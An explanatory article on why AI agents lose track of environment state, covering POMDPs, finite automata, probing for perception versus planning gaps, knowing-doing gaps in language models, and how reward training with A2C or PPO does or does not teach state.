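# Why AI agents lose track of the state of their environment, and what measurements of the failure show

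## What does it mean for an agent to keep track of state?

An AI agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a maze, a folder of files, a booking database or a website. It receives information, chooses an action, and then receives new information that depends partly on that action. State tracking means working out which facts about the environment are true now, and correcting the answer as things change. An agent that gets this wrong may delete a file that another program has begun to use, or sell a seat that someone else booked a minute ago.

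A small example shows most of the difficulty. An agent has to move a log file into an archive, but only if the file is unlocked. The file starts out locked. The agent then receives three identical notices, one after another, that a background process has toggled the lock. Each toggle reverses the lock, but the notices don't include the resulting state. The agent may now move the file, because the lock went from locked to unlocked, back to locked, and then to unlocked again. The example simplifies a test of language models in *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), which used four files and a random toggle after the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands.

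### The agent loop

An agent is usually modeled formally as a loop in which the agent receives an observation and takes an action, the action changes the environment, and the changed environment produces the next observation. A policy is the rule that picks the action in each situation. A reward is a number attached to each step that measures how well the agent is doing. In the file example, the reward might be +1 for archiving an unlocked file and −10 for touching a locked one. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over many steps, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that it collects more.

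Many current agents have a large language model (LLM) as their policy. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is a function that the model can call by writing a command, for instance to list a folder, query a database or move a file. The output comes back as text. The context is all the text the model can see when it produces its next output, and the context window is the limit on the length of that text. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) describes how tool results, user messages and the model's own reasoning accumulate in the context until they reach the limit. The model's weights normally stay fixed during a task, so anything it carries from one step to the next has to be in the context or in an outside store.

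### State, observation and history

The state is the set of facts about the environment at a given moment that determine what each action will do. In the file example, the state is whether the file is locked and, once the agent starts moving things, where the file is. An observation is what the agent receives at one step. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* defines the history as everything the agent has perceived and every command it has issued up to the present.

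Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, write out the same terms for a language-model agent. The state includes the contents of a database and the user's preferences. Actions are replies and tool calls, and observations are user messages and tool output. The history at step t is then the sequence

h_t = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_t),

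with o for observations and a for actions. The agent never sees the database as a whole. It sees the rows that its queries returned, as they stood when it asked.

Some questions don't require an agent to track state. The boiling point of water at sea level is the same whatever came earlier in the conversation, so a question about it is stateless. But the answer to whether the log file is locked changes after every notice. The simplest kind of policy, which maps the latest observation straight to an action, can't handle the log file correctly. The second and third notices are word for word the same, yet the agent should leave the file alone after one and move it after the other.

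*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) measured how well a system can answer questions if it ignores changes. In one task, three people standing in a line swap places, and the system is asked whether one of them is to the left or right of another. A "stateless" baseline, which always answers from the starting positions, scored 100% before any swap and 48% after one, which is about chance. GPT-3.5 fell to that level after two swaps. GPT-4o, which is well behind the models of late 2026, followed ten swaps almost without error.

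### When the history leaves the state uncertain

Sometimes even a perfect reader of the whole history could not name the current state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, use the example of a robot in an office building. It sometimes stays put when it tries to move, and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. The standard model of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which has six components:

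- a set of states, S
- a set of actions, A
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected reward for action a in state s
- a set of possible observations, Ω
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′

The first four alone make up an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent always sees the current state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

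Since the agent in a POMDP cannot know the state, the best it can keep is a belief state: a probability for each possible state. After an action a and an observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum adds up the chances that the environment moved to s′ from each state it might have been in. The factor O then weights the result by how well s′ fits the new observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

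Suppose the background process in the file example is unreliable, and each announced toggle fails one time in ten. The file starts locked. After one notice, the probability that it is unlocked is 0.9. After two, it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the file is probably locked again. After three, it is 0.18 × 0.1 + 0.82 × 0.9 = 0.756. The best answer is then "unlocked", but it is wrong about one time in four, and each further notice makes the agent less certain.

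Once an agent has correctly computed its belief state, nothing else in its history would improve its knowledge of the present. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore split the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief state, and a policy, which uses the belief state to choose an action. Either part can be faulty while the other works.

The model also assigns a penalty to gathering information. In the same paper's best-known example, an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 but identifies the tiger's side 85% of the time. After the agent hears the tiger once on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so it is better to lose 1 point and listen again. After two matching sounds, the probability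 that the tiger is on the left rises to about 97% and the expected value to about +6.7. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. With the unreliable lock, the agent can run a command that displays the lock's current value. At a probability of 0.756, it should do so if the penalty for touching a locked file is large.

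### When the history fixes the state

In the original example, the toggles always work and the starting value is known, so each toggle switches the probability that the file is unlocked between 0 and 1. One can still write this as a POMDP, but the history leaves no uncertainty about the state. Allchin (2026) trained small networks on tasks of this type and states in *When Does Reward Teach State?* that "this is not POMDP belief-tracking". The agent only has to compute a known function of the history and remember the result.

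Keeping track of state is easy for a conventional program. Mouseli and Moayedi note that a simple replay of the history recovers every lock in their test exactly. Many planning programs of the 1990s calculated the current state the same way, from a known starting state and fixed rules. A learned agent has no such replay built in, so it must learn the updating rule in training and then apply it every time.

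The two cases are easy to confuse because the agent cannot see the state in either. When the state is really uncertain, a wrong answer may have been the best available guess, and the remedy is usually another observation. When the history determines the state, a wrong answer is always a mistake, because the agent already had the information it needed. Abichandani and colleagues treat a language-model agent's history as its belief state, which is sound because the history contains all the information the agent has. But the agent may still have to work out the state from that history. In the log file example, the word "locked" appears once, at the start, and "unlocked" never appears, so the agent has to count to find the current state. Practical tasks often mix both cases. An agent can work out the effect of its own edits to a booking database, but another customer's purchase may not appear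 in its history until it queries the database again.

The standard mathematical object for the fully determined case is the finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of input symbols, and a transition rule that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, write the rule as

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t),

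where q is the state, σ the input symbol and δ the transition rule. Their elementary example is the parity counter, whose state is one bit and whose two inputs are "toggle the bit" and "do nothing". With 1 for a toggle and 0 for doing nothing, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The locked file is a parity counter under another name:

| Event | Symbol | 1s so far | Parity | Lock |
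|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | even | locked |
| First notice | 1 | 1 | odd | unlocked |
| Agent lists the folder | 0 | 1 | odd | unlocked |
| Second notice | 1 | 2 | even | locked |
| Third notice | 1 | 3 | odd | unlocked |

Tracking parity, or whether a sequence of 0s and 1s has an even or odd number of 1s, takes only one bit of memory. But changing any symbol, however far back, reverses the final answer, so an agent cannot rely on the most recent symbols or a general impression of the sequence. Allchin turns parity into a control game in which the agent picks some of the symbols, the rest are random, and the only reward comes at the end, if the number of 1s is even.

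### Why one error spoils later steps

In an automaton, the future depends only on the current state and the inputs still to come. An agent with the right state can therefore forget the rest, but if its state is wrong, handling later inputs correctly does not help. Suppose the agent overlooks the second notice. After the third, its record reads "locked" while the file is unlocked, and the only harm is that the file stays where it is. When a fourth notice arrives, the agent correctly switches its record, which now reads "unlocked", and moves a file that has just become locked. This breaks the rule two notices after the original mistake.

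After one slip in tracking whether a file is locked, an agent's record stays wrong through every later toggle unless a second slip cancels the first. A command that locks the file corrects the record, because the file ends up locked whatever its earlier state. A command that displays the lock's state also corrects it. A robot that estimates its position only from its own movements has a related problem, because small errors, such as those from a slipping wheel, add up. The textbook chapter *Acting with Reasoning* describes this method, called dead reckoning, and notes that the estimates soon become too inaccurate to use.

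Unlike the parity counter, a language-model agent with its full history in context can recount from the beginning at every step. An error at one step therefore need not carry over to later steps, unless the model writes down its wrong conclusion and later relies on it.

Mistaken actions are harder to correct than mistaken counts. If the agent moves a locked file to the archive, a program that was writing to it may fail or start a new file, and recounting the notices won't undo that. Every later step and observation then starts from the altered environment, which in a deployed system may include a live customer database. Abichandani and colleagues make the same point about code generation, where small early errors compound until the work is far from the intended solution.

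### Four ways to get the locked file wrong

If the agent leaves the file where it is after the third notice arrives, it has failed, because the file was unlocked. Someone who sees only the agent's commands cannot tell what caused the failure.

The agent may have failed to gather the information it needed. If the opening message had left out the lock's starting value, the agent could not have worked out the final value by counting the three toggles. One command would have displayed the value, but the agent did not run it.

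The agent may instead have had the starting value and all three notices, but kept acting on "locked". That value is stale, meaning that it was true when the agent recorded it but later events changed it. State drift is acting on a stale value when the history contains evidence for the current one. Here the agent only fails to finish the task, but if the file had started unlocked, the same mistake would have led it to move a locked file. A trained network has a perception gap when it could hold the current state but does not encode it.

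A third agent has a planning gap. It correctly works out that the file is unlocked but still does the wrong thing, perhaps because it ends the task too early. Mouseli and Moayedi switched off the reasoning of two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and instead gave them an accurate table of every file's lock and location. Reasoning had reduced the models' rule-breaking commands, but the table did not reproduce that drop, so having the facts was not enough. This is only a hint of how easily the step from state to action can fail, because a table in the prompt is not quite the same as a state the network has worked out for itself, and the leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than these two.

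The remaining possibility is an optimisation failure, in which training does not produce a working parity counter even though the network has ample room for one bit of memory. Such a failure can cause either a perception gap or a planning gap. Allchin observed it on parity. A small recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries an internal memory forward, learned to report the state perfectly when training supplied the right answer at every step. The same kind of network did no better than random play when trained with a weak reward-based method.

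## How can a failure to perceive be told apart from a failure to plan or to optimise?

An experimenter can separate these failures only by knowing the true state at every step, the best score any agent could reach, and whether the network has enough capacity to store the state. Ordinary tasks rarely provide any of this information, so Allchin built small artificial tasks that provide all of it. Most of the agents are recurrent networks with about 63,000 parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about large language models, but the method also applies to those models.

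### A game with a hidden automaton

Each task is a finite automaton with transition rule δ and a set F of accepting states. An episode runs for T steps, each of which produces one symbol. With probability p the agent chooses the symbol, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether the current choice is its own, and how many steps remain, but it never sees the automaton's state. It receives no reward until the end, when it earns 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 if not.

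In the parity game, the agent wins if the number of 1s is even. If the agent controls the last step and knows the parity so far, it can always win by choosing 1 when the count is odd and 0 when it is even. If it has lost count, its chance of winning is one half. When the environment controls the last step, the chance is one half whatever the agent did earlier.

Because the experimenter knows the rules, backward induction gives the best success rate that any agent could reach. This calculation is the oracle. Let V(q, r) be the probability of ending in an accepting state when the automaton is in state q, r steps remain, and the agent plays as well as possible:

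V(q, 0) = 1 if q is in F, and 0 otherwise

V(q, r) = p · maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r−1) + (1−p) · meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r−1)

The term with p covers the steps the agent controls, where it picks the best symbol a. The other term covers the random steps, where the value is the average over all symbols.

For parity with p = 0.5, V(even, 0) is 1 and V(odd, 0) is 0. With one step left, the agent can reach "even" from either state, and a random symbol gets there half the time:

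V(even, 1) = V(odd, 1) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

With two steps left, every symbol leads to a state worth 0.75, so the value is again 0.75, as it is for episodes of any length. Random play wins half the time.

Allchin divides the agent's success rate by the oracle's. On the parity task, perfect play therefore scores 1, and random play scores 0.67 because it succeeds at a rate of 0.5 and the oracle at 0.75. Without the random-play baseline, a reader could mistake a score of 0.67 for partial success when the agent has learned nothing. The baseline varies by task and is 0.48 when the agent has to make a binary number divisible by 3. Allchin excluded tasks in which random play already matched the optimum.

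### Probe and capacity test

Normalized reward shows how well the agent plays. To find out whether the network encodes the state, Allchin records its internal activations while it plays and trains a linear classifier, the probe, to name the true state from them. The probe learns from 70% of the episodes, and its accuracy on the other 30% counts. An agent may spend most of its time in one state, so the yardstick is a classifier that always names the most common state. The probe gap is the difference between the two accuracies. Recovery is the same difference as a share of the room for improvement:

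recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

If "even" and "odd" are equally common, a probe with 80% accuracy has a gap of 0.30 and a recovery of 0.6.

A low probe gap could also mean that the network is too small or of the wrong kind. The capacity test checks this by training the same kind of network on sequences of random symbols, with the correct state as the target at every step. The recurrent network passed, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. A plain transformer, the architecture behind most language models, scored 54% on long parity sequences, which is about chance, so a low probe gap in a transformer trained on reward would not show that reward training was at fault. A network can also fail the capacity test because it had too little training data. On one task with ten symbols, the recurrent network seemed unable to learn the state from 10,000 samples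 but learned it perfectly from 104,000.

Together the measurements give a verdict:

| Normalized reward | Probe | Capacity test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 1 | high | pass | the agent encodes the state and plays well |
| low | high | pass | planning gap |
| low | near chance | pass | perception gap |
| near 1 | near chance | pass | perception gap, with a shortcut that earns the reward anyway |
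| any | near chance | fail | no verdict on reward training |

The boundaries between perception and planning failures are conventions. In a set of 153 random automata, Allchin counted recovery below 0.5 as a perception gap, and recovery of at least 0.5 with normalized reward below 0.85 as a planning gap. Only two of the 106 perception gaps were shortcut cases, with a reward of 0.85 or more.

### Where the deficit sits and how it arose

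The table has no row for optimisation failure because the term describes how a deficit arose, while "perception gap" and "planning gap" describe where it is. The labels can therefore overlap. If a network passes the capacity test but its reward-trained twin does not encode the state, training has failed to find an encoding that the network could hold, and the agent has both a perception gap and an optimisation failure. A planning gap can also result from optimisation failure.

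The failure may come from a weak training method, too little training, or a reward that carries hardly any information about early moves. To find out which, an experimenter has to change the training while keeping the task and the network fixed. When Allchin gave a weak method five times as much training, the agent learned the divisible-by-3 task almost completely but made no progress on parity. The shortcut case is different because the optimizer worked, but the reward didn't require the agent to track the state.

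### Why reward cannot decide

It is hard to tell from reward alone why an agent failed, as Allchin's task mined_ean shows. Allchin built the task by converting the checksum rule for retail barcodes into an automaton with 20 states and ten symbols. The agent's normalized reward was 0.18, the same as for random play, since a random string passes the check 10% of the time and the best play succeeds 55% of the time. The probe gap was only 0.03, although the network had passed the capacity test. The agent therefore had a perception gap, because it had not learned to keep the running sum.

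In ends_with_1000, the agent wins if the last four symbols are 1, 0, 0, 0. The oracle formula gives a best success rate of 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. Random play succeeds one time in sixteen, which is a normalized score of 0.20 when divided by that best rate. The agent's normalized score was 0.41, better than random but far from optimal. The probe gap was 0.62, which indicates that the state could be decoded, so the shortfall is classed as a planning gap.

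Across all the tasks, the reward shortfall had a rank correlation of −0.29 with the probe gap, where −1 would mean that a larger shortfall always went with a smaller probe gap and 0 would mean no relation. The drop in reward on longer episodes was also weakly correlated with the probe gap, at −0.25. Both coefficients are rough because the set of tasks is small. Clearer evidence comes from the nine tasks with a reward shortfall of at least 0.25, whose probe gaps ran from 0.03 to 0.65. Rewards alone could not show which agents needed help encoding the state and which needed a better policy.

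### Does the agent use the state that a probe can read?

The probe is a separate classifier that the experimenter trains, so it may compute the information itself instead of reading it from the network. Even if the information is in the network, the network may not use it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for the first doubt. They gave every word in a vocabulary a random label, so that a probe could only succeed by memorizing the labels. Using the activations of ELMo, an early language model, a probe with a hidden layer identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy, but it also got 92.8% of the random labels right. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and only 71.2% on the random labels. High accuracy from a flexible probe is therefore weak evidence about the network. Allchin used linear probes and a similar check.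 For perception gaps, the risk is instead that a probe that is too simple might miss a state that is present. When Allchin switched to a more flexible probe, 103 of the 106 perception gaps remained.

Whether a network uses the information a probe reads is harder to settle. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments that edit a network's activations to see whether its output changes, and their results conflict. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations, and the model then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. But when Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical information that probes could read very well, the model's predictions did not necessarily get much worse.

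Allchin ran a similar test on ends_with_101, another task with a planning gap, by pushing the agent's activations in the direction that the probe associates with a different state. The agent's preferred action changed to the one that the transition rule predicts in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on which of five training runs produced the agent. An equally large push in a random direction had the same effect in 4% to 7% of cases. Two of the five agents were no more sensitive to the state edit than to the random push. By contrast, in seven agents trained to predict the state as a side task, the edit worked in 32% to 68% of cases, against 0% to 21% for random pushes. Allchin concludes that a planning gap means poor control even though the state can be read from the activations, and leaves open whether the agent uses that state.

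These two tasks give a further reason for caution, because an agent can play both well without knowing the state. The agent sees how many steps remain, so it can play ends_with_101 optimally by choosing 1 with three steps left, 0 with two left and 1 on the last. Its success rate is then 0.75³, or about 0.42, the same as the oracle's. Editing the state would not change this agent's action, nor should it. A fixed schedule also suffices for ends_with_1000. So the agents that did badly on these tasks had failed to learn the timing, which is a planning failure in a broad sense but isn't a clear case of knowing the state and not acting on it. A task like parity would be a cleaner test, since the right last move depends on the state.

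Failed edits to language models are just as hard to interpret. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) pushed the activations of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, toward a chosen action as it navigated a grid. The model took that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as after a random push. They warn that this does not prove the information is unused, because another edit might have worked.

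When a probe is right and the model is wrong, information was not necessarily lost on the way to the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose the network gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The second score is then −2 or −1, so the network always picks answer 0 and is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe of the internal activations can be right on every one of those errors. But Z can also be read exactly from the output scores, so no information about it was lost before the final choice.

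### The knowing-doing gap

A language model can write down its reasoning before it acts, so researchers can compare the two without a probe. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several buttons with unknown average payoffs. A good strategy has to try buttons that may turn out better than the one that looks best so far. The standard UCB algorithm does this by adding a bonus to each button's average reward so far and choosing the button with the highest total. The bonus is larger for buttons the agent has pressed less often.

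Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized open model, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They ran 64 bandits for 50 steps each. They counted a rationale as correct if the button with the highest calculated score was the right one, and 87% of rationales were correct. In those cases the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% it made the greedy choice, the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%.) The greedy and the correct choice can differ only when the model has never pressed the best-scoring button, so the model failed mostly by not trying new buttons.

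This knowing-doing gap resembles a planning gap, but the payoffs of a bandit never change, so the agent has no changing state to track. The agent knows which action the UCB formula recommends, and Schmied and colleagues had told it to follow that formula. Departing from UCB doesn't always reduce the reward, either. With 20 buttons, the larger Gemma2 models lost less reward over 50 steps than UCB did, because UCB had too little time to benefit from its exploring. After Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B and 9B versions on the rewards from the models' own attempts, both lost less reward, and the 2B model tried more of the buttons.

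Later tests suggest that the size of the gap depends heavily on the model and on how much calculation the task demands. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a version with three buttons. The model worked out the right button in only 13.7% of steps and pressed it in 41.6% of those, so its main trouble was the calculation. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a language model had to choose which of its peers to work with, and it got stuck on one peer in 50% of runs. This fell to 23.3% when the prompt included the UCB formula, and to zero when a calculator supplied the finished scores. At least in this setting, the model could act on a correct score but had trouble producing one. Counting every departure from the formula as a failure to act would have hidden these calculation errors.

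Reasoning before acting seems to help. For tasks that require an outside tool, *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares how often a model correctly judges that it needs the tool but fails to call it with how often the opposite happens. The difference was 42.6 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 points for the version that reasons first. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also traces part of the error in tool use to the step between recognizing the need and making the call.

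### Stronger models and fairer yardsticks

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, 2026) again used a probe, this time on the open models Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss in games with hidden information. The beliefs the probe read from the activations were more accurate than the models' answers when prompted for their beliefs. An agent that acted optimally on the probed beliefs would have earned more than the models did in about 95% of games. This is evidence of a planning gap, but the agent in the comparison is an outside program with perfect access to the probe's output.

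For stronger models, whose activations outsiders can't usually read, Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, relied on written statements. The model runs the inventory of an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden processes, such as port congestion and supplier trouble, affect its costs, and it sees only noisy symptoms. With every order it must explain what it thinks is going on, and a second model notes which problems the explanation names. The oracle receives the same observations, updates a belief state about each process by Bayes' rule, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest order. An oracle that could see the hidden state would have mixed up "did not know" with "knew and did not act". The floor is a simple restocking rule that ignores the symptoms, and the score is

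skill = (cost of floor − cost of agent) / (cost of floor − cost of oracle).

In one run the floor cost $9,101, the oracle $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives a skill of 0.26. Across 50 runs per model, the results were:

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

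All four models noticed the problems about equally well, but two of them still did worse than a rule with no means of detecting problems. The models both underreacted and overreacted. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a blocked port but counted the goods stuck behind it as available stock and stopped ordering while its shelves were empty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure but bought so much protection that it was still paying for it after the closure ended.

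The share of the shortfall due to planning is less certain than the table suggests. The oracle knows the true probabilities, such as how likely congestion is to last another week, while the models got only a description in words. Naming a problem is also much easier than estimating how severe it is and how long it will last. Deb and Krishnan's other measure, how often a model runs out of stock in a week whose problem it has named, is even harder to interpret, because all four models ran out more often in the weeks they diagnosed than in those they missed. This is most likely because severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to exhaust stock.

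In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested separately whether models knew the facts of a situation and whether they chose the best next action. The factual questions (did the last action succeed, what is the agent carrying) and the action questions covered 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service, web browsing and coding. They tested 17 fast systems that choose from a list without writing out any reasoning, and the reasoning model GPT-6.1 for comparison. Among the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the model had answered every factual question correctly, with GPT-6.1 at the top of that range.

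That share is high largely because GPT-6.1 rarely misreads a situation. It got all the facts right in 94% of cases, so most of its errors were bound to occur in those cases. Misreading still tripled the risk of a wrong action, from about 10% of the situations it read correctly to 30% of those it misread.

Li and colleagues also give a condition for when correct factual answers can support the diagnosis at all. Take all the situations S that share the same correct answers, and let G(s) be the set of right actions in situation s. The questions are sufficient if

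⋂ₛ∈S G(s) ≠ ∅,

that is, if at least one action is right in all of them. In the log-file example, questions about where the file is would fail this condition, because the agent should move an unlocked file and leave a locked one alone. An agent could then answer everything correctly, act wrongly and still not have a planning gap, because nobody asked about the lock.

Li and colleagues found models that, in artificial situations that meet the condition, read every fact correctly and chose perfectly when given only the facts, but whose accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to do both from the raw history. A short program that combined the models' own factual answers chose correctly in 96% to 100% of cases, so the models were failing to combine reading with deciding. The deficit was different in the simulated households, where giving JEV, one of the fast systems, further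 facts about the situation raised its accuracy by at most 5 points, while telling it the next sub-goal raised it by 16.

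## When does training on reward teach an agent the state of its task?

Training on reward alone sometimes produces a network that encodes the state of its task, and sometimes leaves the agent playing at random. Allchin compared the two outcomes on tasks for which the recurrent network passes the capacity test. The training algorithm and a property of the task both made a large difference, and anyone can check that property in the task's transition rule before training.

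### Two training algorithms

A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimization) both let the agent play a batch of episodes and then adjust the network so that moves with better-than-expected results become more likely. The adjustment follows the average of

Â_t · ∇ log π(a_t | h_t),

where π(a_t | h_t) is the probability that the network gave to move a_t after history h_t, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that probability fastest. The advantage Â_t estimates how much better the episode went than the critic, a second output trained to predict results, had forecast.

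A2C makes one adjustment per batch and then discards the data. PPO goes over each batch several times, which is more efficient but risky, because the network drifts away from the version that played the episodes. PPO therefore computes the ratio r between the new and the old probability of each move, and maximizes

min(r · Â, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · Â).

This limit removes any benefit from pushing a move's probability more than 20% beyond its old value in the favored direction. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested it on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where random play scored 0 and the best result scored 1, the average score was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it.

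### Parity and divisibility by 3

Allchin ran both algorithms on parity and on a task called mod_3, in which the agent wins if the sequence of 0s and 1s, read as a binary number, is divisible by 3. Episodes lasted 4 to 32 steps, and the agent controlled half of those steps on average. Allchin also varied how much of the final reward each move received. Equal credit gave every move the full reward, while discounted credit gave earlier moves slightly less. Each figure below is an average over five runs, with reward as a share of the oracle's.

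| Training | Parity reward | Parity probe gap | mod_3 reward | mod_3 probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, equal credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted credit | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, equal credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted credit | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

Allchin had written down two rival explanations before running the comparison: either A2C was too weak, or a single reward at the end of an episode carries too little information for any algorithm. The results favor the first, and Allchin dropped an earlier conclusion that sparse reward cannot teach state. The evidence is clearer on parity, where only the PPO agents did better than random play, than on mod_3. On mod_3 with discounted credit, switching from A2C to PPO raised the probe gap by only 0.06, while discounting alone had raised it by 0.13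 under A2C. The PPO agents also estimated and scaled the advantage differently from the A2C agents, so the clipped objective may not explain all of the improvement.

Training directly on the state can produce probe gaps of about 0.46 on parity and 0.60 on mod_3. Even PPO fell well short of these gaps, and its results varied widely from run to run.

Training A2C for five times as long helped only on mod_3. Across ten runs, the mod_3 reward rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe gap from 0.02 to 0.34. On parity, the reward was still 0.67 and the probe gap 0.02.

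Allchin also added to each step's reward the change in the oracle's value for the current state. The probe gap rose to 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on mod_3, about as high as when an extra loss trained the network to predict the true state. The parity result is hard to explain because the oracle's value is 0.75 for both "even" and "odd" until the last symbol, so the added reward should differ between the two states only at the very end.

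### Larger counters

The mod_3 task belongs to a family of tasks that test whether a binary number is divisible by k. The agent only has to keep the remainder q. Appending a digit b doubles the number and adds b, so the remainder becomes (2q + b) mod k. A larger k means more remainders to tell apart, but the recurrent network passes the capacity test at every k.

The next table compares the ordinary PPO agent to one trained with the extra loss for predicting the true state. The last column gives the ordinary agent's probe gap as a share of the other agent's.

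| k | Reward | Probe gap | Share of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The agents recovered most of the reference at k = 2 and 3 but less than a third at k = 11. The decline isn't smooth, and with five runs per task the differences between k = 5, 7 and 9 mean little. Predicting the state also became more useful for playing well. It added nothing to the reward at k = 2 but 0.43 at k = 11.

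### Automata in which no symbol merges two states

The number of states alone does not explain these results. Parity and the k = 2 task both have two states, but only parity is hard. In the k = 2 task, doubling the previous remainder always gives an even number, so the new remainder is the latest digit and the agent can ignore all earlier digits.

Allchin attributes the difference to whether any symbol merges two states. In a permutation automaton, no symbol does, so different states always lead to different successors on the same symbol. The log file's lock is a permutation automaton if the only events are toggles, because a toggle swaps "locked" and "unlocked". A command that locks the file would merge the two states. The counters with odd k are also permutation automata. For example, doubling the remainders 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 modulo 5 gives 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, with no repeats.

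To test the idea on new cases, Allchin generated 153 automata with three to seven states, classified them by their transition rules, then trained five PPO agents on each. Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 produced a perception gap, 8 a planning gap, and 9 neither. Of the other 50, 20 produced a perception gap, 13 a planning gap, and 17 neither. The result depends little on the recovery threshold for a perception gap, which Allchin set at 0.5. With any threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, 75% to 87% of the permutation automata fall below it.

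A second part of the prediction failed. Allchin had added a measure of how much an agent's control can improve its chances, and the combined rule correctly sorted all 15 original tasks into hard and easy. But among the new permutation automata, 30 of the 38 that the rule marked as easy had perception gaps. Permutation structure still predicted perception gaps in new cases, but 20 of the other automata had them too, and Allchin found no structural property that distinguishes those 20.

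The overall rates depend on how Allchin chose the sample. The permutation automata that the rule marked as hard make up about 1% of suitable automata drawn at random, but Allchin deliberately included a much larger share of them in the 153 cases.

### Why an early move receives almost no credit

Allchin offers a possible mechanism: random symbols hide the effect of an early move from the final reward. Suppose the agent controls step t, and let Q(a) be its probability of winning if it picks symbol a there. Let d be the difference between the largest and the smallest Q(a). Since the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, step t contributes on average

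E[Q(a) · ∇ log π(a)]

to the training signal. The probabilities of all symbols must add up to 1, so the terms ∇ log π(a) average to zero over the agent's choices. Subtracting the same number from every Q(a) therefore changes nothing. Subtracting the midpoint of their range leaves no value larger than d/2. If B is an upper limit on the average size of ∇ log π, then

signal from step t ≤ ½ · B · d.

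A move that does not affect the chance of winning contributes nothing on average.

Random symbols shrink d. Let v(q) be the chance of winning from state q. One random symbol earlier, the chance from q was the average over the states that the symbol might lead to:

(Pv)(q) = meanₐ v(δ(q, a)).

In a permutation automaton, this averaging never increases the overall differences between states. Let σ be the largest fraction of those differences that can remain after one random symbol, and assume that σ is below 1. For parity, σ is 0, because a random symbol leads to "even" half the time from either state. For divisibility by 5, σ is cos(π/5), or about 0.81.

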